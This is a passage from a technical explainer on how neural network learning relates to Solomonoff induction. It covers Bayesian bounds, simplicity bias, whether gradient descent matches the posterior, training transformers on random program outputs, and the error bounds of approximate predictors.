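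Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, used this idea to prove an upper limit on the error of Bayesian learning with neural networks. (SLT is singular learning theory, which describes this kind of learning, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction.) The learner starts with a uniform prior over all parameter settings within some range. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example and predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging over all the settings.

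Choose any one setting, w, as a benchmark. Let V be the share of parameter space in which networks give almost the same answers as w, meaning that the log-probability of either label differs by at most ε bits on every possible input. Over N examples,

learner's expected log loss ≤ w's expected log loss + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

The proof uses the dominance argument again. The settings close to w start with a combined weight of V, so the learner's total loss is never more than log₂(1/V) bits above theirs. Here log₂(1/V) plays the role of program length in Solomonoff induction.

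For example, if 500 parameters must each lie within a thousandth of their range and the rest are free, log₂(1/V) is about 5,000 bits. With a million examples and ε = 0.001, the learner loses at most about 6,000 bits more than w, or 0.006 bits per label. Making ε ten times smaller might require about 3.3 more bits of precision in each of the 500 parameters, or 1,660 bits in total. Over a million examples that would save only 900 bits, which is less than the added precision requires, but over ten million it would save 9,000.

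As with Solomonoff induction, the examples don't have to be independent, and the inputs may change after training. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors might be given pictures taken indoors. To allow this, V counts only networks that agree with w on every possible input, which makes V smaller.

### Does this amount to bounded Solomonoff induction?

The theorem holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, which are not universal computers. Its usefulness depends on which functions have a large V. Bushnaq had hoped to prove a stronger result. *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an earlier sketch, proposed that Bayesian learning with transformers (the basis of large language models) and recurrent networks (which feed their results back into themselves) is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, time and memory.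 Gradient descent would then be a low-compute approximation of that bounded induction. In December 2025 Bushnaq added a note that the sketch "contains many mistakes" and that the later post supersedes it.

The equivalence remains unproved. It would require two results, both of which Bushnaq states as conjectures:

- A mixture of bounded programs predicts as well as a mixture of networks, up to a fixed number of bits. This is plausible, because a program can simulate a network if it has enough time and memory.
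- A mixture of networks predicts as well as a mixture of bounded programs, up to a fixed number of bits. Bushnaq considers this "likely false" for arbitrary types of network.

The second conjecture might still hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Some of the parameters could store a program and the others could run it. But it is hard to keep unused parameters from interfering whatever their values. If a unit is switched off, its outgoing parameters can take any value, but only while another parameter keeps it off. Short programs therefore occupy less of the parameter space than they should, and Bushnaq's attempts always multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than one.

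Such a factor might not hurt prediction much. If it were 2, a 1,000-bit program would start with weight 2^(−2000), and the learner would lose at most 2,000 bits, plus Nε, relative to that program. Unlike the double counting in Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, the factor wouldn't apply to a source's random bits, because the hypotheses here output probabilities. A factor of 2 would rule out a strict equivalence, but the learner would still be a good general predictor if anyone could carry out the averaging.

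### Small parameters and short programs

A result from 2026 connects program length with something that engineers already do. Most training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, have unlimited working memory and store each parameter with fixed precision. These networks can run any program. Musat proved that the smallest total size of the parameters needed to compute a function f approaches

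K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in units set by the precision. In those units, the total size of the smallest network is essentially the number of parameters that aren't zero.

The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero parameter carries more information than its value. We can turn a network into a program by listing its non-zero parameters and their positions. If there are n non-zero parameters, each position takes about log₂ n bits. We can turn a program into a network by encoding the program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large table of parameters, then adding a small circuit that reads the table and runs the program.

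The two sides match only for enormous programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero parameters, but the table in Musat's proof would need about 375,000.

With the right strength of weight decay, the network with the best possible training score compresses the data almost as well as the best MDL hypothesis. The ratio between their total description lengths approaches one as the task becomes more complex. This links an ordinary training objective to Kolmogorov complexity, but only at the global optimum, which gradient descent may not find. The optimal network is also a single hypothesis, so it has the weaknesses of MDL described earlier.

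Musat also asked whether the link extends from the best network to a whole prior over networks, and obtained partly negative results. Suppose we draw every parameter independently and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero parameters stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. If that number goes to infinity, the probability of drawing a network with small total parameter size goes to zero. The second case includes the usual ways of initialising a network. Whether it could still produce a sensible prior over functions remains open, because a function can have high probability even if most of the networks that compute it have large parameters.

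We also can't subtract a fixed number of bits for each non-zero parameter. Roughly 2^(n log₂ n) functions need n non-zero parameters. With a penalty of 10 bits per parameter, the functions at a given n have a combined weight of about 2^(n log₂ n − 10n), which exceeds 1 once n passes 1,024 and then grows without limit. The total weight is infinite, so it can't serve as a prior. A larger fixed penalty only raises the n at which this growth begins.

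### What kind of simplicity do networks prefer?

Experiments on small networks show a strong preference for simple functions before any training. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random parameters for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function each network computed. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. A uniform choice would almost never produce the same one twice, but some simple functions appeared repeatedly. A function's frequency fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The researchers estimated complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that looks for repeated passages.

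Sterkenburg warns against reading this as evidence that networks have discovered an objective measure of simplicity. Any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so it favours what is simple by its own standard. Lempel–Ziv complexity can also differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of π have high Lempel–Ziv complexity but low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print them. We therefore need to understand and justify a bias towards low Lempel–Ziv complexity, as we would any other inductive bias.

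*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers also use several measures of simplicity that disagree with one another. Some count a function as simple if its output varies slowly as the input changes. Others are based on how much the output varies overall, or on the order in which a network learns things. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, shows how far these measures can differ from program length. One line of code can compute it, but changing any single bit of the input reverses the answer, so by the standard of slow variation it is about as complex as a function can be.

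The preference for simplicity also depends on the network's design. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who weakened the preference by moving networks into a chaotic regime and found that the networks generalised worse. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other researchers have built networks that favour complex functions. It also describes experiments on transformers whose preference for simplicity is so strong that one can construct noisy data sets on which they fail to learn. The universal prior still gives complex hypotheses some weight, reduced by a known amount, whereas a network can evidently penalise complexity too little or too much.

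### Does training sample from the Bayesian posterior?

Suppose random networks did have a good prior. A Bayesian would update that prior on the data and predict by averaging over the resulting posterior. Gradient descent instead follows a path from a random starting point, so it can only reach solutions that a series of local improvements leads to. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, a comment on Bushnaq's ideas, gives this as a reason to treat Bayesian updating and gradient descent as completely different learning algorithms.

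Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call it "likely false" that training a real network amounts to sampling from the posterior. Gradient descent with carefully scaled noise would sample from the posterior in principle, but would have to run for an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also produces the wrong distribution at small scales, even if it favours the right broad regions.

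Researchers can test the idea with guess and check, which draws random parameters, discards every network that makes a training error, and measures how well the remaining networks predict. If the right function takes up a share p of parameter space, we expect to need at most 1/p guesses. In effect, the method chooses among about 1/p functions, so the Occam theorem applies with log₂(1/p) in place of program length. If p is 2^(−30), about 2,800 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% with a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure. But finding the function could then take about a billion guesses, which is already a lot of computation, and for most interesting functions p is probably far smaller.

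Peleg and Hein used guess and check on tasks with two categories and at most 32 training examples. Gradient descent found networks that predicted better than the random networks that fitted the training data. Yang and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite with much more data. They used a technique from physics to estimate how much of parameter space each level of accuracy occupies. Among networks that fitted the training data, the most common level of accuracy was often at least as high as gradient descent achieved.

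Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each of which was either +1 or −1, on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. Guess and check is hopeless with 300 examples and ten categories, because if each label were a separate one-in-ten guess, only one network in 10^300 would fit them all. Instead, they took a random walk through parameter space that became less likely to return to a level of accuracy each time it visited that level. They calculated how many networks lie at each level from the corrections needed to make the walk visit all levels equally. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

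For the basic network, the accuracies on new images were as follows:

| Training images | Digits: typical random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Most of the other networks showed the same trend, though for one deeper network on digits the gap grew between 300 and 600 images. So the amount of parameter space that functions take up explains part of how well these networks generalise, and the path of gradient descent explains another part, especially when data are scarce. If gradient descent only approximated sampling from this posterior with less compute, it would be odd for it to predict so much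 better.

These figures are for typical individual networks, but a Bayesian would average the predictions of all the networks. The log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the individual log losses, and it can be much lower when the networks make different mistakes. The experiment shows that gradient descent beats a random draw from the posterior, but leaves open whether it would beat the full average.

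Florian Wenzel and colleagues compared gradient descent with approximate averages over the posterior on larger networks in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). On image and text classification, the averages predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when the researchers made the posterior "colder", which means treating the data as stronger evidence than Bayes' rule allows. This suggested a problem with the prior, the model of the data or the sampling.

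In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled much more thoroughly, using hundreds of specialised processors, and found that Bayesian averages outperformed ordinary training. They also found that the benefit of cold posteriors came largely from the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. But the averages did surprisingly badly on corrupted images unlike the training data. Correct averaging doesn't make up for a prior that gives too much weight to hypotheses that fail on new kinds of input.

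Gradient descent can look roughly Bayesian in simple cases. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points, and sorted the solutions into groups. Gradient descent favoured one group, but after a correction with one adjustable number, the proportion of solutions in each group almost matched an approximate posterior. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy problem. The posterior is also over that network's parameters, so it would resemble Solomonoff induction only if the network's prior resembled the universal prior.

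### Are transformers a special case?

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, proposed that the comparison might work especially well for transformers. They put forward four hypotheses:

1. We can model transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction.
2. Transformers approximate it more closely than other prediction methods do.
3. They do so when making predictions after training.
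4. Gradient descent approximates it during training, better than other training methods do.

One argument that gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction relies on two pieces of evidence. The first is that neural networks can imitate any computer. A recurrent network can do this with as few as 1,058 units, if it has unlimited precision. The second is the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large random network already contains small networks that would learn the task well on their own. Training might then work like Solomonoff induction, by finding the useful small networks and giving them more influence.

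Neither piece of evidence establishes how much weight each program gets, which is what the universal prior makes a claim about. Young and Witbrock suggest that one might build a mixture by averaging the parameters of networks that imitate different programs, but this generally doesn't average their predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the parameters gives a = b = 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

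Young and Witbrock also discuss evidence against their hypotheses. They report that in experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. Practical networks also have limited precision, which restricts how much they can remember while imitating a program. Young and Witbrock therefore add three weaker hypotheses. Transformers might behave like Solomonoff induction with limited memory or like a mixture of simpler machines, or gradient descent might find simpler kinds of machine faster and so give them more weight.

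A mixture of simpler machines could still predict many sources very well, as context tree weighting does, but it would lose the guarantee on the others. For example, no machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise every sequence of some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, because the count can exceed what its memory can hold. Schmidhuber's program search learned this pattern.

The third and fourth hypotheses describe two different learning processes. During training, gradient descent changes the parameters in response to the data, somewhat as a mixture changes its weights. Afterwards the parameters usually stay fixed, and the network has to infer from its input what kind of source produced it. A network can therefore learn to predict in a more Bayesian way than gradient descent does, if its training data favour this. The most direct way to encourage Solomonoff induction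 would be to train a network on the output of random programs.

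## What happens when networks are trained on the output of random programs?

Training a network on the output of random programs makes approximating Solomonoff induction an ordinary optimisation problem, because the network with the lowest possible expected loss would predict exactly as a bounded version of Solomonoff induction does. Small networks have matched the ideal forecasts almost perfectly on simple families of sources, where researchers can calculate those forecasts. Networks also predict the output of a universal machine well, and some of what they learn from it helps with real text and code, but nobody has measured how far these predictions are from the ideal.

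### Why the best network is a Bayesian mixture

Suppose we make each training sequence in two steps. We pick a source ν at random with probability w(ν), then run it to get a sequence x. The network sees x but not ν. Across the whole training set, x turns up with probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all the sources,

which is the Bayesian mixture with prior w. If the network gives each sequence x the probability π(x), its expected log loss is

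Σ ξ(x) · (−log₂ π(x)) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖π).

The first term, H(ξ), is the mixture's expected log loss, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence between the mixture and the network, which is smallest when the two assign the same probability to every sequence. So the network with the lowest expected loss makes the same forecasts as the mixture. If we choose the source programs by tossing coins and stop each one after t steps, the mixture is the time-bounded universal mixture.

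The three-program example shows how this works without Bayes' rule. The starting weights of "all 0", "repeat 01" and "fair coin" were in the ratio 4 : 1 : 8, so a typical training set of 3,328 sequences contains 1,024, 256 and 2,048 from them respectively. All 256 sequences from "repeat 01" and about 8 from "fair coin" begin with 01010101. The next symbol is 0 in all 256 from "repeat 01" and in about 4 of the 8 from "fair coin". To minimise its loss, the network should therefore predict a 0 with probability 260/264, or 0.985, which is the mixture's forecast.

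With longer sequences, the network can't just memorise how often each continuation occurred. There are about 10^315 sequences of 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17, so almost every sequence it is given is new. It has to learn a method that works out from the earlier symbols what kind of source produced them, and that still works once its parameters are fixed. Researchers call this amortised prediction, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the Bayesian argument in 2019.

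D(ξ‖π) is Li and Teng's η, measured against the bounded mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) derives the same identity for a network that predicts how the world responds to an agent's actions. Each bit of expected loss that training removes brings the network one bit closer to the mixture.

In an earlier online discussion of AI safety, one participant concluded that such predictors are feasible because one can train them by sampling a "bounded Solomonoff ensemble". Sampling is easy, since each training sequence takes one run of one random program and no search, but this doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can train efficient networks that come close to the minimum for every polynomial time limit, because those networks would perform universal extrapolation.

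### Tests with a known answer

A few families of sources are simple enough for researchers to calculate the mixture's forecasts exactly. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review several tests that compare networks with these exact forecasts, most of them from their own group at Google DeepMind. The simplest used LSTMs, recurrent networks that learn what to keep in memory. After training on tosses of many coins with different biases, the LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian forecasts for new coins. The researchers could also match the networks' internal states to running counts of heads and tails.

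In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the total loss of the trained networks differed from that of the exact Bayesian method by on the order of 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). The networks had also learned the prior of their training data. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as the exact method for the first pattern also does.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, extended these tests and were the first to train networks in this way on data from a universal machine. They compared transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, and two recurrent types with extra memory, one arranged as a stack and the other as a tape. Each of the five came in three sizes, all tiny by current standards. The largest recurrent networks had three recurrent layers of 128 units, and the largest transformer had six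 layers and represented each symbol with 256 numbers. The researchers trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols and repeated every run from three random starting points.

They generated the first kind of data with prediction suffix trees, the models on which context tree weighting is based. For each sequence, they started with a single node and split it in two with probability 1/2, then did the same with each new node, down to a depth of 24. They gave each leaf a coin with a random bias and used the finished tree to generate the sequence. Context tree weighting makes the best possible forecasts for these data.

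The largest transformer and the largest LSTM performed as well as context tree weighting. On a sample sequence, the transformer's forecasts nearly matched the ideal ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues plot each network's regret, which is how much its log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source. Average regret ranges from roughly 8 to 18 bits over 256 symbols, and larger networks of every kind did better.

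Half of the trees never split, so half of the sequences were tosses of a single biased coin. A good average could therefore hide failures on deep trees. But when the researchers sorted the results by depth, the networks did about equally well on shallow and deep trees, though they had some trouble with contexts of medium length.

### Running random programs

For the most general data, Grau-Moya and colleagues built a small universal machine called BrainPhoque. It has seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two are brackets that mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the current number. The researchers drew each instruction at random only when the machine reached it, to avoid generating code that would never run. They also skipped unmatched brackets to keep every program valid.

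Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. If a program printed fewer, they counted the network's loss only up to that point. The training target is therefore a bounded mixture rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. They prove that such mixtures approach the universal mixture as the limits on program length, running time and output grow.

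Each of these programs prints one fixed sequence, so a predictor that knew the program would have no loss. A network's regret is therefore its entire log loss. The plotted regrets average roughly 70 bits or less. Guessing uniformly among 17 symbols would lose 4.1 bits per symbol, or 1,046 bits over a full-length output.

The average is good largely because only about one program in 5,000 printed anything irregular. A network that predicted ideally on all the other programs and guessed uniformly on the irregular ones would have an average loss at most about 0.2 bits above the ideal. The average therefore depends very little on how well a network predicts the irregular programs, which are the interesting ones.

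Nobody knows the mixture's loss on these data, so the researchers calculated an upper limit for it. They took the program that produced each output and removed instructions that had no effect, such as a step to the left followed by a step to the right, which often shortened the program by a third. Each instruction is chosen at random from seven, which takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so a trimmed program of 20 instructions limits the mixture's loss to about 56 bits. Every network had a lower average loss than the calculated limit.

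A network can beat the limit and still be far from the ideal. The trimmed program may not be the shortest, and other programs that print the same output add to the mixture's probability. If the limit is 56 bits and a network has a loss of 30, the mixture's loss might be 29 or 10. No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the mixture, so the network's 30 bits would be a better upper limit on the mixture's loss.

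### What carried over to other data

The third kind of data came from 15 tasks in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts problems by the type of memory they need. The tasks include reversing a string, adding binary numbers and finding square roots. Each sequence consisted of questions and answers from one task, and the researchers scored only the answers. A network trained on all 15 tasks together had to infer from the examples which task each sequence came from. Larger networks of every kind did better, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

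Grau-Moya and colleagues took networks trained only on the output of random programs and tested them on the 15 tasks and the Markov data without further training. For the Markov data, they first trained new networks on programs with a two-symbol alphabet. Transformers transferred most to the tasks, and LSTMs to the Markov data. The gain in accuracy on the tasks was small, and it was measured against a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. A network can beat that predictor just by learning that symbols that have been common so far will probably stay common.

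### Beyond the training length

The Bayesian argument covers only sequences like those in the training data. Genewein and colleagues stress that on other sequences, a network's behaviour depends on its design and can differ from the mixture's by any amount.

Networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols were then tested on sequences of 1,024. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length, and the LSTMs got worse only gradually. The transformers failed soon after symbol 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly blame the numbers that mark each symbol's position in a transformer's input, because those for positions after 256 never appeared in training. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and needs no such numbers.

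A network that matches the mixture for 256 symbols and then fails lacks the mixture's guarantee that total error stays limited. In theory, we could keep training on longer and longer sequences, but whenever we stop, the network will have been trained only up to some maximum length.

### From random computation to real text

Random neural networks can take the place of random programs. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) feeds random characters through an LSTM with random parameters, then feeds the output through another random LSTM, and so on. The first pass turns noise into something partly predictable, and each later pass can add more structure.

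Bloem proves that this process can imitate a universal machine. A single LSTM can carry out one step of a Turing machine, and random parameters have some small probability p of producing a suitable LSTM. Since n steps take about n suitable LSTMs in a row, the mixture gives the machine's output at least about p^n times the probability that the machine itself gives it. If p were 2^(−50), the mixture could need 50,000 extra bits to encode the output of a source that needed 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees little for long computations.

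Bloem kept a store of sequences, half of them random and half a single repeated character. In each round, a new random LSTM rewrote some of the sequences, and a transformer trained on others drawn from the store. After training on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters, the transformer had to predict Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the Linux source code without training on any of them. Bloem compared it with a Markov model that learned from the same 512-character context and predicted each character from up to five characters before it.

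The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model on the real data, and larger ones did better still. This result is stronger than the one from Grau-Moya and colleagues' transfer test, because the Markov model also adapts to its context. But the transformers did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial data sets. For example, they failed to learn a source that repeatedly prints six random bits and then the same bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledges that a universal predictor should handle such simple tasks easily.

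Bloem then trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux. It reached about the same final loss as a transformer with no earlier training, but about a million sequences sooner. The initial training had taken 20 million sequences, so if all sequences take the same compute, it would save as much compute as it used only after about 20 such uses. The transformer also kept much of its ability on other kinds of data after the further training.

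Random LSTMs produced better training data than BrainPhoque, even when Bloem raised BrainPhoque's limits on memory, program length and time. LSTMs run efficiently on graphics processors, so they may have done more computation in the same time. Their outputs may also happen to resemble natural language more closely. If so, the better results would reflect a prior that suits text, and would not be evidence that the training data came closer to the universal mixture.

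### Choosing better programs

Most random programs print something trivial, so one may want to sample interesting ones more often. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this is possible without losing universality. One can draw programs from almost any computable distribution, as long as every finite beginning of a program has a positive probability and that probability goes to zero as the beginning gets longer. The result is the universal mixture for some other reference machine, because a computer can convert fair coin tosses into instructions with the desired frequencies, and one can build this conversion into the machine.

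The distribution over programs must not lose probability as programs are extended. If a program's weight were 4^(−length) instead of 2^(−length), its two one-bit extensions would together have only half its weight. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that, on tosses of a fair coin, the resulting forecast would give the actual next bit a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

They then fitted a simple model to programs with interesting outputs, in which the probability of each instruction depended on the previous two. This raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02% to 2.5%. When they released the paper in January 2024, they had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data.

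A newer method uses a second network to choose the programs. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues train two randomly initialised transformers, a generator that writes programs for a universal machine and a learner that predicts their output. They reward the generator when a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Programs the learner already predicts well hardly move the parameters, and noise moves them in unrelated directions, so both should receive little reward. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by printing random bytes.

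The learner never trained on natural data, although Cowsik and colleagues used its performance on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its loss on text, images, speech and music fell predictably with more computing power, at rates comparable to those of networks trained directly on natural data. When the researchers instead drew programs from a fixed universal prior, the loss fell much more slowly.

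The comparison suggests that the constant factor by which universal priors can differ matters a lot in practice. However, the generator changes throughout training, so the learner never has a fixed mixture as its target. The Bayesian argument therefore doesn't establish which prior the finished learner has.

### How close are these networks to the ideal?

Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss, averaged over sources drawn from the prior, into three parts: the randomness of the sources, the extra loss from not knowing at the start which source is producing the data, and the network's distance from the mixture, D(ξ‖π). Even the ideal predictor incurs the first two. The third has three possible causes: the network may be unable to represent the mixture, it may have been trained on too few sequences, or the optimiser may not have found the best parameters.

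The first of these causes could be serious for the universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the obvious way to imitate programs of up to 1,000 steps would need a network about 1,000 layers deep and wide enough to run many programs side by side. Their largest transformer had six layers. A network can sometimes find a shortcut that needs fewer steps, but nobody knows how many programs have such a shortcut.

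Genewein and colleagues give an example from chess, in which Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to copy the judgements of Stockfish, a program that searches through possible moves. The largest transformer solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles without any explicit search, while Stockfish solved 99.8% with 0.05 seconds per move. A trained network can therefore provide much of the benefit of a long search, though in this case not all of it.

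To measure D(ξ‖π) on random programs, we would need the mixture's loss, which we could calculate by brute force for very short programs. BrainPhoque has about 280 million programs of ten instructions, and an ordinary computer could run them all for 1,000 steps, but each further instruction multiplies the number of programs by seven. An exact test is therefore possible only for very short programs or for families, like the suffix trees, that have an efficient exact method.

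Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. They suggest that text, code and mathematics come from such varied sources that training on them is like training on a heavily biased but roughly universal mixture. Their main evidence is that Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed the images to 61.7% and the audio to 30.3%. The Chinchilla figures exclude the model itself, which is about 140 times the size of the data. But Genewein and colleagues also cite Fabian Falck and colleagues, who found that language models systematically violate a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the gap to Solomonoff induction is still large and will never close completely.

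*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is only a necessary condition for Solomonoff-like induction. Any general predictor should exploit obvious statistical patterns, so compressing well is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" such induction. Suwandi similarly argues that neither a low measured loss nor good prediction of unrelated text proves that a network is close to the mixture.

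A more informative test would use data that a short program can predict but simple statistics cannot. One of Bloem's artificial data sets comes close. It lists consecutive whole numbers from a random starting point, without spaces, as in 583719583720583721. Someone who notices the counting can predict almost every digit, whereas a Markov model can use only the repetition of the leading digits. Bloem's transformers did only slightly better than the Markov model on these data.

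## How much does imperfect optimisation cost?

Imperfect optimisation adds little error on average, but it can ruin the forecasts for a particular source. Li and Teng proved both results in October 2026. If a predictor's expected total log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, its total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η, averaged over sources drawn from the prior. But on a single source with a K-bit program, the excess can be around η × 2^K. The mixture's guarantee of a small total error on every source therefore doesn't extend to a predictor that is close to it only on average. These theorems show what can happen and do not measure the error of any real model.

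### What a small average gap allows

For a source with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that

total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is roughly the exact mixture's limit. The second is the extra loss from approximation. Data from this source make up a share w of everything the mixture produces, so an extra loss of G bits on the source adds only about wG to the average. If the average can rise by up to η, G can be as large as η/w. Under the universal prior, w is at least 2^(−K), so the second term is at most η × 2^K.

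Suppose η is 0.001 bits, which is a far smaller gap than anyone could expect from a real network on varied data.

| Weight of the source | Exact mixture's limit | Extra term, η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 1,000 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 1.1 million |
| 2^(−100) | 69 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

A forecast of 50% adds half a unit of error when the right answer is certain. For a source with a 10-bit program, imperfect optimisation adds about one unit, as much as two such forecasts. For a source with a 30-bit program, which is about as long as four characters of text, it may add a million units, but only over a long sequence, because no forecast adds more than two units.

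The length of the data also matters because, as Suwandi points out, no computable predictor can keep its gap to the universal mixture below a fixed η for ever. Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol. The mixture gives that sequence some positive weight w, so the gap must eventually grow by about w bits per symbol. If w is 2^(−1000), this growth is far too slow to notice. Still, for a predictor we can run, the theorems apply only up to some chosen length.

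### A predictor that fails on one rare source

To show that the η/w term is unavoidable, Li and Teng construct a predictor that incurs it. In their example, the source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening symbols of that sequence a probability of 2^(−30). The predictor copies the mixture's forecasts, except that after this opening it replaces the next N forecasts along the sequence with 50/50.

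Each replacement adds at most one bit to the gap, and only if the data begin this way, which has probability at most 2^(−30). The average gap after N replacements is therefore at most N × 2^(−30) bits, which stays within 0.001 bits for up to about 1.07 million replacements. But when the data come from the chosen source, they always begin this way, and each of those replacements adds half a unit of error, for a total of about 537,000.

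This matches the upper limit only if the opening is about as rare as the source itself. If many other sources began the same way, bad forecasts after that opening would affect them too and use up the budget sooner. For the universal prior, Li and Teng therefore use openings of m ones, a zero and m more bits, each followed by zeros for ever. There are 2^m such openings, so at least one has no program shorter than m bits. The number of ones gives the opening's length, so a program needs no extra bits to mark where the opening ends. As a result, the mixture's probability for the opening is within a constant factor of the source's weight. The penalty of order η × 2^K then occurs for infinitely many sources, however small η is, although the constant depends on the reference machine.

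Suwandi's analysis shows that the damage can be greatest after the data have identified the source. At any point in the data, the amplification from the source's rarity equals the source's current weight divided by its starting weight. Early on, this ratio is close to one, since common sources fit the data just as well and bad forecasts would cause errors on those sources too. Once the data have singled out a source with a starting weight of 2^(−30), the ratio approaches 2^30. The exact mixture makes most of its errors while the source is still uncertain. An approximate predictor can match it through that stage and then fail once the source is clear and prediction should be easy.

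The constructed predictor copies the universal mixture, which is uncomputable, but computable predictors can have the same problem. Suwandi proves that for any fixed length, a predictor that stores its forecasts in a finite table can have a penalty of the same order. It is not known whether limits on running time, size or the training method would reduce the penalty. The flaw is contrived, and gradient descent might never produce one like it, but a low average loss doesn't rule it out.

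Larger gaps leave much more room for failure. Over a million symbols, the earlier learner loses a hundredth of a bit per symbol more than the mixture, so η is 10,000. With that gap, it could forecast 50/50 for all the remaining data after any opening with a probability below 1%. Its average loss therefore guarantees almost nothing about its predictions for a source that accounts for 1% of the data.

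### Why the average stays small

In the example, the predictor makes about 537,000 units of error on a source with weight 2^(−30). This adds 0.0005 to the average, which is below the limit of 0.00069. The limit would instead allow about a thousand bad forecasts on each of a thousand such sources, but not a million on each.

For this reason, we can't find the average penalty by averaging the worst cases, which would count the whole budget once for every source. Each source has weight w and a worst-case penalty of η/w, so it would contribute η to the average, and infinitely many sources would give an infinite total.

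Li and Teng instead derive the average exactly:

average error of the predictor = average error of the mixture + the predictor's squared distance from the mixture.

The averages are over sources drawn from the prior. The last term, which is at most 0.69η, is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of forecasts on data from the mixture.

The identity holds because the mean squared distance from a group of numbers to any value r equals their variance plus the squared distance from r to their mean. At each step, the numbers are the sources' forecasts, and the mixture's forecast is their weighted mean. In the three-program example, after the data 01, "repeat 01" has a third of the weight and predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 1, while "fair coin" has two thirds of the weight and gives 0 a probability of 1/2. The mixture's forecast is therefore 0.667. A forecast of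 0.7 would have an average squared error of 0.0567, compared with 0.0556 for the mixture. The difference, 0.0011, is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.667.

The result also holds for log loss, but it fails for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. In Li and Teng's example, one source prints only ones and has weight 3/4, and the other prints only zeros. The mixture first predicts a one with probability 0.75, but a probability of 0.9 would give the lowest average Hellinger error. Since the mixture isn't at the minimum, a small step in the wrong direction raises the error much more than the same step from the minimum would. With η = 0.001, the average error can rise by about 0.006.

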